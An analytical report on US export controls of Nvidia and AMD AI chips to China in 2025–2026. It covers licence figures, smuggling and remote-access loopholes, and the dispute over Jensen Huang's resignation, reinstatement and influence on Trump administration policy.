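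Huang's worry about software is harder to dismiss. Feith told the Senate that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and AI Frontiers noted that immature software makes training on Chinese chips slower and more expensive. But if Chinese-made chips have cornered the home market, as James concluded, Chinese programmers have to write software for them, which could gradually close the software gap, however few chips Huawei makes today.

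Feith replies that China set out to replace foreign technology long before the chip controls, and came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without any comparable ban. His examples show that China would pursue self-reliance anyway, but the controls could still speed it up, since a company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has a stronger reason to put up with Huawei's.

On production, the evidence so far favours supporters of chip restrictions, though Huang may yet prove right about software. Huawei's order book would help show whether competition from Nvidia is holding it back. If Huawei had unsold chips whenever Nvidia was free to sell, Nvidia's sales would be costing Huawei revenue. If Huawei sold every chip it made regardless, factory capacity would be limiting its sales, and controls on chipmaking machines would slow it more than any sale of H200s could.

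### Whether a lead in chips brings a lead in models

Sacks and Krishnan expect exports of American chips to spread American models too. AI Frontiers traced the idea to 5G, where a country that bought Huawei's equipment also had to use its software. Buyers of Nvidia's chips don't have to use American models. Developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 Chinese models released in 2024. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and many of its users were Western companies running it on American chips.

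AI Frontiers attributed the appeal of open models to privacy and customisation, since a company or government can run one on its own machines and adapt it to its needs. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so more American chips abroad could lead to more use of Chinese models.

Many Western companies choose Chinese models even though they can buy American ones, so a lead in chips does not secure a lead in the use of models. It may still secure a lead in quality, since the strongest models are American. But a free model can win many customers even if it is a few months behind.

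DeepSeek's success in early 2025 seemed to show that clever engineering could replace chips, because it offered its R1 model at about 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1. Rhodium Group rejected this conclusion, arguing that developers with more chips can adopt the same methods and build something bigger. DeepSeek itself had said that the shortage of chips was holding it back.

The evidence is also hard to interpret because Chinese developers may have trained their models on smuggled or rented American chips. In that case, the models' quality shows how leaky the controls are but is little evidence of whether compute matters. They may have used distillation too, which Feith described as sending huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and training one's own on the answers. This gives a developer some of the benefit of the rival's compute without owning the chips. An honest record of where Chinese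 companies trained their best models, on which chips and with whose data, would separate these explanations. A model that matched the leading American ones but was trained entirely on Huawei's chips, without distillation, would badly weaken the case for restriction.

### What the licensed chips would add

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licence files for Nvidia and AMD on 19 November 2026. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

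Nvidia rates the H200 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H20, which the administration itself blocked in April 2025, at 148 trillion. One H200 therefore matches about 6.7 H20s on this measure. If all 879,000 approved chips are counted as H200s, they equal about 5.9 million H20s. This estimate is conservative because AMD's chip is somewhat faster than the H200.

That figure applies to training. When memory bandwidth is the limit, as it often is in inference, an H200 is equivalent to only 1.2 H20s, and the approved chips are equivalent to just over a million H20s.

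Licensed chips also don't always ship. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped, and several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 each, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at about $30,000 each. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced in November that the shipments had stopped, but gave no reason.

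Feith's figures imply that China had compute equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. He cited a middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s or their equivalent by then, and said they made up about a third of China's compute. The H100 calculates as fast as the H200, so the two count equally when comparing this total with the numbers above.

| | Chips | Equivalent in H20s, by calculating speed | Addition to China's compute at the end of 2025 |
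|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | about 879,000 | 5.9 million | about 44% |
| Sold, August to October 2026 (Nvidia only, at $30,000 each) | about 80,000 | 0.5 million | about 4% |

The approvals would thus have mattered a great deal to China if Beijing had let the chips in, but they were small compared with American production. An H200 performs fewer than half as many 8-bit operations as a top Blackwell chip, so the approved chips come to about 6% of the computing power that the Institute for Progress expected the United States to produce in 2026. Such a sale does America little harm if the measure is global market share, as Krishnan proposes. It could do a lot of harm on Amodei's argument, because his concern is whether China reaches the scale needed for the most powerful systems, even if America has far more computing power.

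Another objection concerned the buyers. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. The four account for 31% of the chips approved, but he treated approved chips as if they had been shipped. The Commerce Department answered that the January rule imposed significant extra security conditions, and Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

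The government could use customs records, rather than ask Nvidia, to determine how many H200s have been delivered to China. Licensed H200s pass through the United States on their way to China and incur the 25% tariff there, so the records should show how many entered the country bound for China.

### Whether chips stay with permitted users

Export licences protect American security only if the chips stay with the approved buyers. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of diversion, in which chips reach a forbidden user after a sale that looked lawful. Sacks argued the next month that people talked about smuggling as if the chips would fit in a briefcase. He said they came in racks eight feet tall that weighed two tons, so an inspector could easily check that they were still in place.

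The description fits Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks, but a server with eight H100s, which the United States has barred from China since 2022, weighs about 130 kilograms. Inspectors also cannot easily check a rack unless they know which building it is in and the owner lets them in.

Huang changed his position on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China through smuggling. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) contrasted his years of public certainty with his House interview two days before the Senate testimony,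 in which he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall.

Huang told the senators that he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025. That date is too vague to show whether he already knew of it when he spoke in Taipei. He said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had not knowingly diverted anything.

Estimates of the quantity vary widely. Feith cited a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is 750,000 to 1 million chips. That is roughly as many as BIS had licensed for Nvidia and AMD together.

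*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents part of SemiAnalysis's evidence. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But *No Red Flags* reports that the machines arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The prices are good evidence that AI servers take this route, but they do not identify the chips inside or prove that a particular shipment was illegal. SemiAnalysis keeps its other sources private.

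In a March 2026 indictment, federal prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker and Nvidia customer, of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Feith said it could be the largest export-control case in American history.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose purchases led to the congressional inquiry, presents a harder problem because those purchases looked lawful. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) summarises the New York Times' reporting. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly formed Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience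 of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because Megaspeed counted as Singaporean.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers went on supplying it. McGuire suspects that Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, was one of them. Inspur is on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology, but the rules did not stop Aivres from buying chips inside the United States. Mast's committee also alleged that Nvidia's licence applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries.

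Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but is still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating too. Huang said he could not answer for companies that bought chips from his customers. McGuire sees at least a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia, but acknowledges that nobody has established how many chips went to China or whether Nvidia knew. To find out, investigators would have to trace the chips through each sale to particular data centres, using records from Nvidia and all its customers.

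Such a count would still miss remote access. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and get back a trained model. An inspector would find every chip in place, even though the company gets most of the benefit. ByteDance and Alibaba have used large numbers of American chips in South East Asia, according to AI Frontiers. For most of the period such rentals were legal, because export controls applied to the movement of goods. The Biden administration issued a restriction on remote access in its final days, but the Trump administration undid it, Feith testified. The Trump administration did not restrict large rentals until November 2026.

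Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could apparently also buy the chips outright. Feith testified that when the administration abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also stopped enforcing an older ban on sales to these subsidiaries, which the Biden administration had folded into the rule. Subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could then buy servers full of Blackwell chips, even while Trump was publicly refusing to let China have them, until BIS announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

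## Huang's resignation and return, and the dispute over his influence

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that the board brought him back on 23 November at Trump's urging, days after rejecting Huang's offer to return. Critics who already thought Huang had too much say over chip policy saw Trump's help as further proof. But the episode is more direct evidence of Trump's influence over Nvidia than of the company's influence over him.

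### How Huang got his job back

On Sunday 22 November, Trump posted that Huang's return would be best for the company and the country. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Trump had privately asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the directors. The directors needed assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026).

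Nvidia acknowledged that its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Semafor, citing one unnamed source, reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting himself (Mollman, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Trump declined to confirm it. Officials attributed Trump's campaign to reinstate Huang to worries about the economy (CBS News, *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day of the announcement.

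Several investigations continued after Huang returned. The Justice Department was leading a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed, the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether Nvidia had misled investors, and independent directors were looking into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. Mollman reports that a Justice Department official said on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement helps Huang, but the inquiry was unfinished and the administration had just campaigned for his return. In early December Nvidia disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls and delayed its quarterly filing, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

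Huang denies wrongdoing. He testified that he never suspected the former executive of being a Chinese agent. He also denied that she or any Chinese official had asked him to oppose export controls or to lobby Trump for sales of the H200 or Blackwell. Prosecutors have not charged her with any offence.

### What Huang said under oath

Two House committees questioned Huang in private for nearly twelve hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He had a handful of private calls a year with Trump and met Lutnick, his other main contact, about as often. According to Mollman, Huang said of the president, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service."

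There may be few records of these conversations on Nvidia's side, so investigators may have to rely on whatever the government kept. Other employees generally attended Huang's meetings with Trump and Lutnick, but not his calls with Trump. Huang said he routinely deleted messages and had changed the settings on some of them, and he could not recall whether he had deleted any he had exchanged with either man.

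Huang told the Senate that Trump called him twice during the eleven days. In the first call, Trump asked about Huang's family and said he "would be delighted" to see him return, according to Ewall-Wice's (2026) report on the hearing for the Daily Beast. Vance called once and offered to have the administration tell the board that Huang's return would not endanger national security. Huang told the directors about the offer. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said Huang had testified that Vance phoned the board himself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Khanna says Vance 'has a lot to answer for' after Huang's testimony*), but Huang is not quoted as saying this.

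The committees also asked about the $25 million that Nvidia gave towards Trump's White House ballroom. Huang said the White House had solicited the money. He did not know who had made the request, but said it was not Trump and, to his knowledge, not Lutnick. The gift came about a month before Trump approved the H200, and Huang called the two unrelated. At its recent rate of revenue, Nvidia makes $25 million in sales in less than half an hour, so the gift was a cheap way to please Trump, if that was its purpose. The request was also hard to refuse, because it came from an administration that was deciding what Nvidia could sell.

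Political Wire's *White House Lawyers Provided 'Guidance' to Huang's Team* (2026) quotes a Politico report that White House lawyers exchanged emails and calls with Huang's attorneys before he testified. The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang received White House guidance ahead of congressional testimony* (2026) reports that Huang's side handed over the emails after lawmakers asked about the "guidance" his lawyers had received. The guidance may have covered executive privilege, a president's right to keep some conversations confidential. On the day of the House interview, the White House and the Justice Department both said they had not told Huang to invoke it, according to Edwards's *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull* (2026). Huang described his dealings with the administration only after its lawyers had advised his own, though a White House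 has a legitimate interest in what a witness will say about talks with the president.

### Three explanations of his influence

Officials may simply have agreed with him. Sacks and Krishnan defended the platform argument publicly and in detail, and Trump made exporting the American stack official policy in July 2025. Huang called the end of the diffusion rule "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that other companies and allied governments had also protested against the rule. The administration's later decisions also seem to reflect a policy with limits, since it licensed an older chip for China but withheld the newest.

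This explanation does not easily account for the security side of the decision. Huang told the House that he was unfamiliar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and deferred to the government on them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He could explain to Trump how developers choose a platform, but someone else had to judge what the Chinese military might do with an H200. Lutnick had also given a different reason from Huang's for the return of the H20, justifying it as part of a trade bargain.

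Leading Democrats think access and money bought the policy. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money from selling out, according to Hendrix. Khanna and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed to the timing of the ballroom gift. Their case does not depend on an explicit exchange of money for licences. Huang could put his argument to the president privately and repeatedly while Nvidia paid for a project Trump cared about, and a sympathetic president might then have given the company the benefit of the doubt on a close decision. No testimony so far connects the gift to the H200 decision, and the one-month gap between them is weak evidence because Huang was lobbying almost continuously that year.

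Trump may also have been using Nvidia. He first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales and settled for 25%. He has talked of a government equity stake in the company, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) named Nvidia as a possible next addition. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compared the reinstatement with Trump's interventions at Intel and U.S. Steel and quoted an expert who called the approach "chaotic state capitalism". In this account, export controls let the president sell access to the Chinese market, and Huang pays because he has no other way in.

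Trump's "own ends" could be public or private. The 25% tariff goes to the Treasury. It would raise as much as $600 million, or 24 times the ballroom gift, on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China between August and October 2026. Trump also has a personal interest in the company's success. The Washington Post estimated that he held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock by August 2026 (The Dispute Index, *Trump Nvidia stock*, 2026). CNBC counted 103 Nvidia trades in his accounts, worth up to $97.5 million (Stanciuc, *Trump's accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*, 2026).

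Trump's sons are officers of firms that have invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family's Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026). *Trump's Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal* (Tangermann, 2026) names the data-centre company Hut 8, linked to Eric Trump, and the investment firm 1789 Capital, linked to Donald Trump Jr. It also cites an estimate that the president gained up to $15 million when Huang returned.

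The White House says independent managers run Trump's portfolio, and the Trump Organization says the arrangement avoids "even the appearance of a conflict of interest". The New York Times noted that Trump's Nvidia shares are a small fraction of his wealth. Even if outside managers chose the trades, Trump could still profit from a decision that raised the share price. Huang testified that he had not known that Trump or Lutnick's family owned Nvidia stock, and that Trump had asked for nothing in return for helping him.

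### The decisions Huang lost

Huang's defeats help to separate these explanations, because each one predicts a different kind of failure.

| Decision | Officials agreed with Huang | Access and money bought policy | Trump used Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 blocked, April 2025 | Fits only if they changed their minds later | Fits badly, since the ban followed the Mar-a-Lago dinner within days | Fits, since a ban creates something to bargain over |
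| Blackwell refused, from November 2025 | Fits, if they wanted to keep the best chips from China | Fits only if his influence had limits | Fits badly, since Trump gave up a possible share of the sales |
| 25% charge on the H200, when Huang had suggested 15% | Fits badly, since it takes money from Huawei's main rival | Fits partly, since Huang won the sale but not his price | Fits well |

The April ban is the hardest decision to explain if Huang could buy the outcome, since neither the dinner nor Nvidia's investment pledge prevented it. Warren and her colleagues could reply that his influence grew during the year, and the H200 approval would support that. But they would then need evidence of what changed between April and December. The ballroom gift is one possible explanation, but so are Sacks's arguments and China's restrictions on rare-earth magnets.

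Trump's refusal to allow Blackwell sales is harder to explain if he simply wanted money, because Huang was willing to pay the same share on them. Trump may have been saving Blackwell for a bargain with Xi, or he may have accepted the security objection to selling it. The explanations are also compatible. Advisers who believed in exports could have supplied the reasons, Huang's calls could have kept Trump's attention on the subject, and Trump could then have set a price.

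### Policy while Huang was away

If Huang's personal access was preventing tighter controls, they might have followed once he left. During his eleven-day absence, Nvidia, under Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, and BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips.

BIS released its interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, on Sunday 15 November. It filed the text for public inspection the next day, and the rule came into force on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, it makes four changes:

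- Exporters need a licence to supply chips that they know will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, and the rule counts linked data centres together.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to a qualifying company with headquarters in the United States.
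- BIS formally removes most of the diffusion rule, which it had stopped enforcing in May 2025.
- BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip if its designer is not on the approved or authorised list. Chip factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The new licence requirements threaten sales in markets where Nvidia had been growing, but removing the diffusion rule completes a repeal that Huang had sought. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal.

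The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although BIS, which answers to Lutnick, normally writes such rules. Other officials may have taken charge because they no longer trusted Commerce to be strict, though the announcement gives no reason. It also repeats the administration's commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", so the officials who tightened the controls still saw a case for exports.

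The timing is still poor evidence of Huang's influence. Officials are unlikely to have drafted so detailed a rule in the three days after he resigned. BIS had also begun tightening before he left, with its May announcement on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The scandal that removed Huang pressured the administration to act against smuggling, so the rule might have appeared that week even if he had stayed. He also kept his access, since both Trump and Vance called him. The halt in H200 shipments is also poor evidence of his influence, because Beijing was already blocking most purchases.

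With Huang back in charge, Trump talked about Blackwell on 30 November and 1 December, but BIS had not approved the chip for China by early December. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027. If BIS then weakens the rule in ways Nvidia requested and cannot justify the changes on other grounds, that would be better evidence of the company's influence than anything that happened in November.

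### The Republican critics

Some of Huang's harshest questioners belong to Trump's own party. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". He also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every relevant document, which is important because Huang routinely deletes his messages.

Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security, according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026). They counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Huang could not tell them how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He said Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export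 compliance. The committees questioned Teter the next day, and the chairmen afterward asked why Nvidia had helped Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for its H200s, according to Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (2026).

These Republicans, and Michael McCaul, who led the Foreign Affairs Committee before Mast, complain that Nvidia's assurances were a poor basis for policy if the company did not know where its chips went. That complaint does not depend on Trump's motives or on whether officials sincerely believed the assurances. Mast and Moolenaar want Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. A statute would leave less to the president's discretion and so reduce the influence of people who can call him directly.

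CBS News reported that Lutnick and a senior Commerce official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news", and Khanna called for his impeachment. Lutnick is the next witness, due to testify in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee has authorised Scott to subpoena him if he does not appear.
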